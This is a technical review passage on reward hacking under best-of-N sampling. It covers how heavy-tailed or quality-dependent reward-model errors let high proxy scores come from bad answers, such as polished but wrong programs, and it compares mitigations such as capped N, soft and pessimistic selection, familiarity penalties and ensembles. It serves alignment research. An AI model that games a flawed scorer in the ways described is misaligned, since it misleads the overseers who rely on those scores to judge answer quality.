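*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an essay by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, made the argument about heavy tails earlier. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score is the sum of true quality and error. When both are normally distributed, fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. An extreme score is therefore very unlikely to come from quality or error alone, and most likely combines some of each. When the error is heavy-tailed, one huge error is more likely than moderately large values of both, so nearly all of a very high score is error.

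Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of this result for true rewards with no upper limit. They model selection as accepting only answers that score above a threshold, and then raise the threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, the average quality of accepted answers returns to the average for all answers. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, the average quality of accepted answers grows without limit. Laplace error, whose tail is exactly exponential, falls between these cases.

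Their main theorem concerns training with a KL penalty. If one answer in a million has an error above 1,000, making such answers appear 1% of the time adds at least 10 to the average error, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If one answer in a trillion has an error above a million, making such answers appear once in 100,000 times also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0002. A model can therefore gain a large proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, without its answers getting any better. Best-of-N cannot do this with so little KL divergence, because it multiplies an answer's probability by at most N.

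Kwa and colleagues tested whether two reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B, have heavy-tailed scores. They looked at the scores of 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling, 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed, but those sequences are unlike anything a language model would normally write. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found only extremely improbable texts with small gains in reward.

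These results make independent heavy-tailed error an unlikely explanation for most over-optimisation, though the researchers could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts. Independent light-tailed error cannot explain the declines Gao and colleagues measured either, so Kwa and colleagues think the error depends on true quality.

### Errors that are largest for bad answers

If the size of the error depends on the quality of the answer, even Gaussian error can make best-of-N worse than choosing at random. Suppose correct answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. To score at least 3, either kind of answer has to be two standard deviations above its average. To score at least 6, a correct answer has to be five standard deviations above its average but a wrong one only four, so a wrong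 answer is about 110 times as likely to score that high.

At extreme scores, a wider spread of scores matters more than a lower average. Gui and colleagues prove that as N grows, the quality of the selected answer approaches the quality level where the Gaussian error varies most, provided there is only one such level. If the worst answers have the most variable scores, best-of-N ends up choosing them.

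In a simulation of this effect, true quality ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 and averaged zero. When the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, the selected answer's quality peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 at N = 512. The peak was at most 1.73, so quality at N = 512 was at most −0.21, below the average for a random answer. When the correlation was 0.8, the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but quality still fell after N = 32. When the scorer's errors were instead largest for the best answers, quality was highest at N = 512, the largest N tried.

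This can happen even when the error is unbiased. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 have a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. Nearly all extremely high scores then come from mediocre answers with large positive errors. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected answers approaches 1, not 0 as the paper says, because among the answers with errors, a better one needs a smaller error to reach a high score. Whether the limit is 0 or 1, very strict selection no longer yields excellent answers.

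*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that errors depend on quality in practice, since a more complicated plan may have a larger impact and also be harder to evaluate. A reader who reviewed the essay argues that a proxy can also stop working altogether in unfamiliar situations. A judge who normally recognises good research proposals may be fooled by one written to manipulate them, and that failure would not behave like random noise.

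### Competition between correct and wrong answers

For tasks with checkable answers, Yano and colleagues describe best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one sample to two is the simplest case. Let $p$ be the chance that a single answer is correct and $a$ the pairwise accuracy, the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one to the same problem. Two samples give a correct result if both are correct, or if one is correct and the scorer picks it, so

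$$V(2)-V(1)=p^2+2p(1-p)a-p=p(1-p)(2a-1).$$

If each sample has a $p=30\%$ chance of being correct, and the reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one $a=70\%$ of the time, picking the higher-scoring of two samples raises accuracy from 30% to 38.4%. If $a$ is below 50%, accuracy falls instead. Pairwise accuracy therefore determines whether accuracy rises or falls at first, while the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers determine the limit it approaches at large N.

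| Pairwise accuracy | Dominant upper tail | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Correct answers | Typically keeps rising, towards 100% |
| Above 50% | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls towards zero |
| Below 50% | Correct answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Below 50% | Wrong answers | Typically keeps falling, towards zero |

The fall towards zero is worse than the return to average that occurs under independent heavy-tailed error. Wrong answers dominate the extreme scores here, whereas independent error gives correct and wrong answers equally heavy upper tails, so neither group dominates.

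If both groups' scores are normally distributed, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger spread. Yano and colleagues estimate where the balance changes. The highest of $n$ normal draws is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Setting this equal for correct answers ($c$) and wrong ones ($w$) gives

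$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If correct answers have a mean advantage of 1 and a spread of 1, and wrong answers have a spread of 1.5, the two maxima meet when $\sqrt{2\log n}=2$, or at about 7 samples. If the spread for wrong answers is 1.25, they meet when $\sqrt{2\log n}=4$, or at about 3,000 samples. If it is 1.1, the formula gives about $5\times10^{21}$ samples. Small errors in measuring the spreads can therefore change the estimate by many orders of magnitude.

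The formula estimates when the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one. Accuracy starts to fall before then, at a point we can find from the quality curve. If half the answers are correct, the curve peaks at a score of 1.8 (about the 84th percentile) when the wrong answers' spread is 1.5, and at 2.8 (about the 97th) when it is 1.25. Accuracy peaks at about 5 samples in the first case and about 30 in the second. By N = 3,000, accuracy in the second case has already dropped from 74% to 63%.

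Yano and colleagues report that $n^*$ closely matched the peaks in their simulations, but this example shows that it can be a hundred times too high when the two spreads are close. $n^*$ also doesn't account for how often the model is correct.

### Scores from newer reward models

Yano and colleagues measured these distributions for six reward models from near the top of RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models rank answers. They scored 10,000 answers to each problem in a dataset of mathematics, formal proof and programming tasks, and reported summary statistics for each model on three sets of mathematics answers. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B.

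On 71% of problems, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the larger variance. If the scores were normally distributed, accuracy on all of these problems would eventually fall as N grew. Yet average accuracy kept rising up to the largest N tested for the four reward models with full results in the paper's appendix. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192.

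One reason for the difference is that gains on some problems can offset losses on others in an average. On the problems where reward hacking occurred with this scorer, accuracy was about 16% up to N = 512 and had fallen to 4.9% at N = 8,192. These problems were a selected group, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such losses are. Each draw of 8,192 answers came from only 10,000 stored answers, so repeated draws usually contain the same highest-scoring answer, and the result for each problem depends on very few answers.

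On many problems, the decline may also start beyond the tested range, or never happen, because the scores are not normally distributed. For one of the reward models, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the wrong answers' scores passed a goodness-of-fit test for a normal distribution on only about 5% of the problems checked. Variance mostly reflects the middle of a distribution and may be a poor guide to its upper tail. A larger variance among wrong answers' scores is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that more samples will hurt.

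### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

In the evaluation with six failures among 65 combinations of reward model and task, Gui and colleagues compared the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt with the average. The answers came from PPE, a public collection that covers mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following, with 32 answers per prompt. All six failures were on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. In the table, ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

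| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Best N | Fall in correctness by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

These results fit the pairwise rule. The two models with ranking accuracy above 50% did best at N = 2, while for the other four every increase in N made the selected answers worse. Only Eurus had a statistically clear rise and fall, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 10.0 points for the fall. The evidence for harm is weakest for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B, where limiting N brought no statistically significant gain after Gui and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Large size did not prevent the harm, since Nemotron has 340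 billion parameters.

Starling-7B is the same reward model whose scores looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. They did not test it on code, so the tails of its scores may differ there. Still, the result is a reason not to treat light-tailed scores as evidence that best-of-N is safe. Its safety depends on which answers get the highest scores, and the distribution of scores alone doesn't show which answers those are.

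The wrong programs with the highest scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and they were more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include documentation and explanations. They were less likely to contain examples or checks of the result. A reward model that gives higher scores for presentation could produce this pattern, but Gui and colleagues did not change these features to test whether the scores changed too.

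The effect of more samples also depends on which language model writes the answers. With Eurus as the scorer, the highest-scored answers from Llama-3-8B were correct 13.0 points more often than its average answer, while those from Claude 3 Haiku were correct 12.7 points less often. As N grew, accuracy fell 1.1 points from its peak for Llama and 17.8 points for Claude. High scores from the other five reward models were also reliable for some language models and unreliable for others. An N that is safe for one language model may therefore be harmful for another, even with the same task and scorer.

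### Does ranking accuracy already predict the problem?

The simulated scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly despite its bad upper tail, but in the PPE data the scorers with bad upper tails also ranked pairs badly. Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each combination into two halves and tested which measures from one half predicted whether limiting N would improve accuracy in the other.

They summarised the results with the AUC, the chance that a measure rates a case where the limit helps as riskier than one where it doesn't. The AUC was 0.983 for the correctness of the top four answers and 0.972 for ordinary ranking accuracy, but this difference is well within the statistical uncertainty. The spread of the highest scores did much worse, at 0.355. A limit clearly helped in only nine of the 130 halves, eight of them on MBPP+, so the comparison depends on very few failures.

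Ranking accuracy might be a worse guide at larger N. With 32 answers per prompt, the top four are the top eighth of the scores, so the data provide little evidence about the top 1%, where the winner usually falls when N is 100 or more. Most of the reward models are also older, and the answers come from Llama-3-8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o mini. The low failure rate outside code therefore applies to modest N and may not hold for current models.

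### Removing the question from the scorer's input

In a second experiment with more answers per problem, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. Four reward models scored the answers, first with the question and then without it. Since the answers stayed the same, any difference had to come from the scoring. With the question included, no reward model had a statistically clear decline.

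Tulu-3 8B did clearly decline when it saw only the answer. The researchers then tried two more versions of the input, one with "[Question omitted]" in place of the question and one with a question from a different problem.

| What Tulu-3 saw | Ranking accuracy | Best N tested | Fall by N = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 points (3.2 to 8.8) |
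| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 points (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 points (−1.4 to 3.4) |

The answer-only version hid the question from Tulu-3, but it also changed the format by presenting the answer as a message from the user instead of as the assistant's reply. The placeholder version also hid the question but kept the usual roles, and the clear decline disappeared. The unusual format is therefore probably part of why Tulu-3 failed, and the experiment doesn't show that missing information alone makes best-of-N fail.

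In the answer-only version, the top 1% of answers were shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a marked final answer, so a preference for long answers does not explain the failure either. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, showed no decline when it scored the same answers without the question, and its accuracy was highest at N = 256.

Low ranking accuracy did not always lead to a decline in answer accuracy as N grew. On GSM8K, Tulu-3 ranked only 56.9% of pairs correctly when given the answer without the question, but the accuracy of the selected answers fell 0.2 points after its peak, well within the noise. None of the four reward models had a clear decline on GSM8K up to N = 256, with or without the question. In a separate experiment, accuracy on GSM8K did fall with OASST-RM-2.1 as the scorer. The scorer may explain the difference, but the experiments also used different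 language models and maximum values of N.

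## Methods that limit over-optimisation in best-of-N

If accuracy falls when N is too large, the simplest remedy is to reduce N. Other methods keep N large but favour the highest-scoring candidates less strongly, or correct the scores before choosing.

### Capping N with labelled answers

Gui and colleagues tested a cap on N across their 65 combinations of reward model and task. On half of the prompts, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were correct less often than the average answer. If so, they capped N at the value that gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise they left N at 32. They then measured accuracy on the other half.

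Compared with best-of-32, the cap raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations. Nearly all of this gain came from the six combinations with bad upper tails, all in code generation, where the average gain was 9.24 percentage points.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N also draws N answers, but then picks one at random in a way that favours high scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the chance of picking answer $i$, with score $r_i$, as

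$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

If three answers score 1, 2 and 3, the highest-scoring one is chosen 40% of the time at $\lambda=0.2$, 67% at $\lambda=1$ and 99% at $\lambda=5$. A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N, and $\lambda=0$ gives a random answer. If $\lambda$ stays fixed while N grows, the output distribution normally approaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta=1/\lambda$, instead of continuing to shift towards higher-scoring answers.

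This gives little protection against a single absurd score. If a fourth answer scores 10, the method picks it 99.9% of the time at $\lambda=1$. Gui and colleagues used a version based on ranks, which avoids this problem. It gained 0.0068 over all 65 combinations and 0.0916 on the six bad ones. Its overall gain differed from the cap's by 0.0017, which was within the statistical uncertainty. These figures imply that soft selection lost about 0.2 percentage points on average on the other 59 combinations, because it sometimes passed over the scorer's top answers where they were good.

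Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and $\lambda$. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, $\mu$. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. At $\mu=15$ it uses 16 samples on average, and the winner's average score quantile is 93.8%, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. If we measure reward by quantile, the KL divergence is at most 0.007 above the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward. Best-of-Poisson is therefore a low-compute substitute for KL-penalised training, but it also optimises the proxy, so too large a $\mu$ leads to the same decline in true quality.

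Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing N, $\lambda$ or $\mu$. It uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the value at which average true reward stops rising. They justify the search with a theorem that true reward, if bounded, has at most one turning point as this value increases.

That is too general, because accuracy can fall and then rise again as N grows. In the previous section's example, the scorer's top 1% of answers were all wrong. If the top 0.01% were correct instead, accuracy under best-of-N would still rise to 61% and then fall, to about 5% at N = 400, but it would approach 100% at very large N. HedgeTune's search is safe when quality has a single peak along the score ranking. Otherwise, a developer should compare settings over the whole range.

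### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses only the scores for the current question. After each new answer, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. It treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the wrong answers' scores appear more spread out, it estimates $n^*$, the number of samples at which the highest-scoring wrong answer scores as high as the highest-scoring correct one. Sampling stops once the number of answers reaches $n^*$, but never before 32, because the estimate is unreliable for small samples.

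With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B as the scorer, the rule gave higher accuracy than best-of-N with far fewer samples on problems where reward hacking occurred. It did not improve accuracy on problems where accuracy kept rising with N. This reward model's scores for wrong answers rarely look normally distributed, so the rule seems to tolerate some departure from its assumptions. It would fail if wrong answers scored higher on average than correct ones, because it would treat the wrong answers as correct. The minimum of 32 samples can also be too high, since accuracy sometimes peaks after only a few.

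### Pessimistic selection and coverage

How much any selection method can achieve depends on how often the language model writes good answers in the first place. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this by *coverage*. Let $\pi^*$ be a better way of answering that we would like to match. Its coverage coefficient is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

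If the model is right 10% of the time, and $\pi^*$ gives only correct answers in the same relative proportions as the model, each correct answer is ten times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the model, so $C=10$. A smaller coefficient means better coverage.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square difference between the proxy and the true reward on the model's ordinary answers. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the answers it returns can be as high as $N\varepsilon^2$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues show that its average true reward falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most about

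$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates, while the second grows because the scorer's errors have more influence. At $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best N is around 100 and the shortfall is of the order of 0.1. The best guarantee any method could give is of the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, or 0.03. Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-N cannot close this gap at any N.

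Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, limits the influence of high scores separately from the number of samples. It gives each answer the weight

$$w(y)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-c}{\beta}\right),$$

where the cutoff $c$ makes the weights average 1 over the N answers. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first it accepts. The weights are those of a model trained with a $\chi^2$ penalty, which punishes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than the KL penalty does.

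Suppose four answers score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. At $\beta=0.2$ the cutoff is 0.3, so the rule never chooses the first two answers and chooses the others with probabilities of 37.5% and 62.5%. At $\beta=0.5$ it can choose any of the four, with probabilities from 5% for the worst to 45% for the best. At $\beta=0.05$ it always chooses the top answer. For small $\beta$, the rule makes no answer more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the model that generated the answers, however large N is.

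With the right $\beta$, the method achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. That $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which developers usually don't know. But for any fixed $\beta$, the average true reward won't fall below a certain floor as N grows, although it can decline towards it.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with a budget of 8,192 samples. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer.

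| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.9 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 5.6 | 4.1 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.0 | 12.1 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 12.4 | 13.1 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

The clearest gain is with the weakest scorer on GSM8K. Many of the other differences are within statistical error. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for it but fixed best-of-N at the full 8,192 samples.

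### Is best-of-N suboptimal?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, contrary to what Huang and colleagues concluded about plain best-of-N. Block co-wrote both papers. Sriraman and Block also note that in the earlier paper's experiments, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly gave better results than pessimism or needed fewer samples for the same result.

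The two theorems are compatible because they use different measures of success. Huang and colleagues measure average true reward, while Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, which is the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh one from the same model, with ties counted as half. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a reward of 100 and all the others have rewards between 0 and 1. A method that always returns the best of the ordinary answers scores at least 99 points below the rare one, but still beats 99.9% of answers. The cases in which best-of-N does badly on average reward depend on rare answers like this, which hardly affect the win rate.

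The papers also measure the scorer's error differently. Sriraman and Block use the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, which is roughly the share of the model's own answer pairs that the scorer puts in the wrong order. Doubling every score leaves best-of-N's choice and this error unchanged, but it changes the squared error. However, the pairwise error counts reversing two nearly equal answers as heavily as reversing two that differ greatly in quality, so a scorer with a tiny squared error can have a large pairwise error if most answers are nearly equal in quality.

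Leaving out constants, the shortfall in win rate under best-of-N is at most

$$N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}.$$

$\mathcal{E}_M$ is the total amount by which $\pi^*$'s probabilities exceed $M$ times the reference model's. If $\pi^*$ makes correct answers ten times as likely, $\mathcal{E}_M$ is zero once $M$ reaches 10. The other term keeps growing with N, so reward hacking remains possible under this measure too.

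For tasks with right and wrong answers, the two measures don't conflict. If the selected answer is correct with probability $a$ and a fresh one with probability $p$, the win rate is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-p)$, so win rate and accuracy rise together. Huang and colleagues agree that tuned best-of-N is near-optimal in this case, and suspect that this is why pessimism gained so little in their experiments.

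For open-ended answers, the choice between win rate and average reward depends on what the developer cares about. Reward models learn from comparisons, and Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists when nobody observes one. This favours win rate, but under that measure a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one count as the same loss. Average reward is better where the severity of a bad answer matters, provided someone can put a number on it.

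### Choosing at random from the top answers

Sriraman and Block also propose a simpler safeguard than pessimism. It draws N answers and returns a random one from the top $1/M$ by score. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring answers. Increasing N makes the estimate of the top tenth more accurate without concentrating the choice on the most extreme scores.

Choosing at random from the top 1/M of answers can beat best-of-N at every N. With the scorer whose top 1% of answers are all wrong, best-of-N peaks at 61% accuracy. A random choice from the top tenth (M = 10) is correct about 72% of the time when N is large, because nine in ten of those answers rank just below the top 1%, where 80% are correct. With M = 100, however, the method chooses only from the top 1%, so its accuracy falls towards zero as N grows.

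The proof that this method "eliminates" reward hacking shows only that, for a fixed M, the guaranteed win rate does not get worse as N grows. The guarantee is weak if M is too large. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where developers can tune N. They give proofs but no experiments.

### Adapting to the scores for each prompt

The right amount of caution may differ between prompts, so Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust it according to how many scores lie close to the maximum. They scale scores to between 0 and 1 and assume that the share of answers within a distance $u$ of the top is about $u^{1/\kappa}$. Under this assumption, about 0.01% of answers score above 0.99 when $\kappa=0.5$, compared with 32% when $\kappa=4$.

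The method estimates $\kappa$ from the scores for each prompt. When high scores are rare, it selects answers much as soft best-of-N does, with weights that rise exponentially with the score, because a cautious rule would seldom return the few high-scoring answers. When high scores are common, it moves towards the linear weights of pessimistic selection. Hsu and colleagues call this a "heavy tail", meaning that many answers score near the maximum, not that there are rare, enormous scoring errors, as in the previous section.

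They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But the shape of the score distribution does not show whether the highest-scoring answers are good. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-N can keep improving even when the scores are heavy-tailed, as long as most answers in the tail are correct.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to lower the scores of answers unlike those the language model usually writes, on the theory that reward models make their worst errors there. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this in three steps:

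1. They collect ordinary answers from the language model and record the reward model's internal representation of each one at a chosen layer.
2. They train a small network to predict that representation from the prompt and the answer.
3. For each new candidate, they subtract a multiple of the network's squared prediction error from the reward score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

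The network predicts well on answers like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Training it requires prompts but no labels. Yu and colleagues consider the form of pessimism used by Huang and colleagues too conservative, because it limits departures from the model's usual output whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about them.

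They trained the network only on GSM8K questions, then tested the penalty with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. The table gives accuracy at N = 512, with the highest accuracy over all tested N in brackets.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
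| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on two of the three tasks but made only a modest difference on MATH-500. The method in the last row ignores the reward score and returns the most familiar answer. It does nearly as well as the combination of reward score and penalty on GSM8K and better on the other two tasks, so much of the improvement seems to come from relying less on a weak reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was highest when the penalty had a weight of 0.8 and the reward score a weight of 0.2.

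The choice of representation also mattered. Predicting the output of a random network instead, as the older method behind this idea does, gave at most 74.9% at N = 512, compared with 81.0% in the same test. However, the penalty does not catch familiar flaws. For example, if the language model often pads its answers and the reward model overrates padding, the padded answers go unpenalised.

### Combining several reward models

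An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and takes the average or the lowest score. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part shared by all the models and an independent part, and both parts have a variance of 1. The error then has a variance of 2 for one model and 1.25 for the average of four, and averaging more models can't bring it below 1.

Taking the lowest score works better against rare errors. If each of three reward models independently overrates one answer in 1,000, all three will overrate the same answer only once in a billion. This advantage disappears if all three learned from the same data to give longer answers higher scores.

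Experiments have found a similar limit. Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Gui and colleagues cite both papers.

### What each method requires

All these methods need several answers and, except for the familiarity penalty used alone, their reward scores. The table lists what else they need.

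| Method | Further requirements | Main setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on N | Correctness labels for a sample of answers | N |
| HedgeTune | True rewards for a sample of answers | N, $\lambda$ or $\mu$ |
| Soft best-of-N | None | N and $\lambda$ |
| Best-of-Poisson | None | $\mu$ |
| Early stopping | None | Minimum number of samples |
| Inference-time pessimism | None | $\beta$ |
| Random choice from the top | None | $M$ |
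| Best-of-Tails | Scores on a scale with a known maximum | Estimated for each prompt |
| Familiarity penalty | Unlabelled prompts and access to the reward model's internal representations | Weight of the penalty |
| Ensemble | Several reward models, ideally with different errors | Average or lowest score |

None of these procedures requires the language model's likelihood for each answer. Gui and colleagues gave missing likelihoods as a reason for not testing inference-time pessimism. Huang and colleagues' theory allows a method to use likelihoods, but their published algorithm for inference-time pessimism uses only samples and scores. Several methods can also run without labels, but to find out whether $\lambda$, $\beta$ or $M$ is set well, a developer still has to check some of the selected answers against the truth.

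## Does failure on close pairs cause reward hacking?

There are two arguments that close pairs cause reward hacking. The selection argument has three premises: reward models trained with a margin objective are least reliable on close pairs, best-of-N sampling makes them score ever closer candidates as N grows, and their errors on close pairs favour bad answers. The training argument is that widening the margin on a close pair can shift probability to an unlabelled answer, which then gains implicit reward. Both arguments depend on what "close" means, because two answers can be close in wording, representation, quality or score.

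### Reward models and subtle errors

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of answers in which one contains a subtle error. For general questions, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then a version with a factual mistake. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o several times and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. They then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

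For a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. If these were the three candidates, best-of-N would return the longer wrong answer.

The table gives the share of pairs that four of the models ranked correctly. A more elaborate style means more detail or more formatting.

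| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 87.2% | 70.2% | 40.2% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

A misleading difference in style seems to cause more errors than similarity does. Two answers are most alike when they share a style, but the first three models do worst when the wrong answer is more elaborate. In those comparisons, Skywork ranked 28.4% of the mathematics pairs and 30.7% of the code pairs correctly, while guessing would give 50%, so its errors are systematic. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does worst when the correct answer is more elaborate.

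The results by subject fit the first premise better. Skywork's average accuracy was 95.7% on safety prompts, where one answer refuses and the other complies, and 54.5% on code, where two programs can look almost the same. But code is also harder to judge, so similarity may not be the reason for the lower accuracy.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how reward models score equally good answers, using 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. If a model gives "red" 5 points, "indigo" 2 and "brown" 1.5, the order is correct, but the 0.5-point gap between "indigo" and "brown" is narrower than the 3-point spread between "red" and "indigo".

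Best-of-N would do no worse here, because "red" is a right answer. Reinforcement learning would push the model towards "red" and away from "indigo" much more strongly than it would push "indigo" above "brown". Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest average on the whole benchmark, scored 81.2 out of 100 on these questions. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same series scored 67.4.

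To test whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict results in use, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's average score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The correlation was lower for scores on the questions with several right answers. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the seven benchmarks not requiring the skill that those questions test. A lower correlation is also what we would expect if arbitrary choices between equally good answers do no harm.

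### What close pairs teach a reward model

Likelihood displacement cannot occur in a separate reward model, because its scores do not have to sum to one. If close pairs damage a reward model, they must do it in some other way.

One possibility follows from an analysis by Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They consider a reward model in which training changes only the last layer. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the hidden states for the two answers in a training pair, and $h$ the hidden state for some other answer. A training step on the pair changes the other answer's score in proportion to

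$$h\cdot(h_w-h_l).$$

A pair with nearly identical hidden states therefore has little effect in a single step. In a very long run, such pairs can have the most influence. If the model can rank every training pair correctly, the direction of its last-layer weights approaches that of the shortest vector $u$ for which

$$u\cdot(h_w-h_l)\ge 1$$

holds for every pair. The pairs that are hardest to separate determine this vector.

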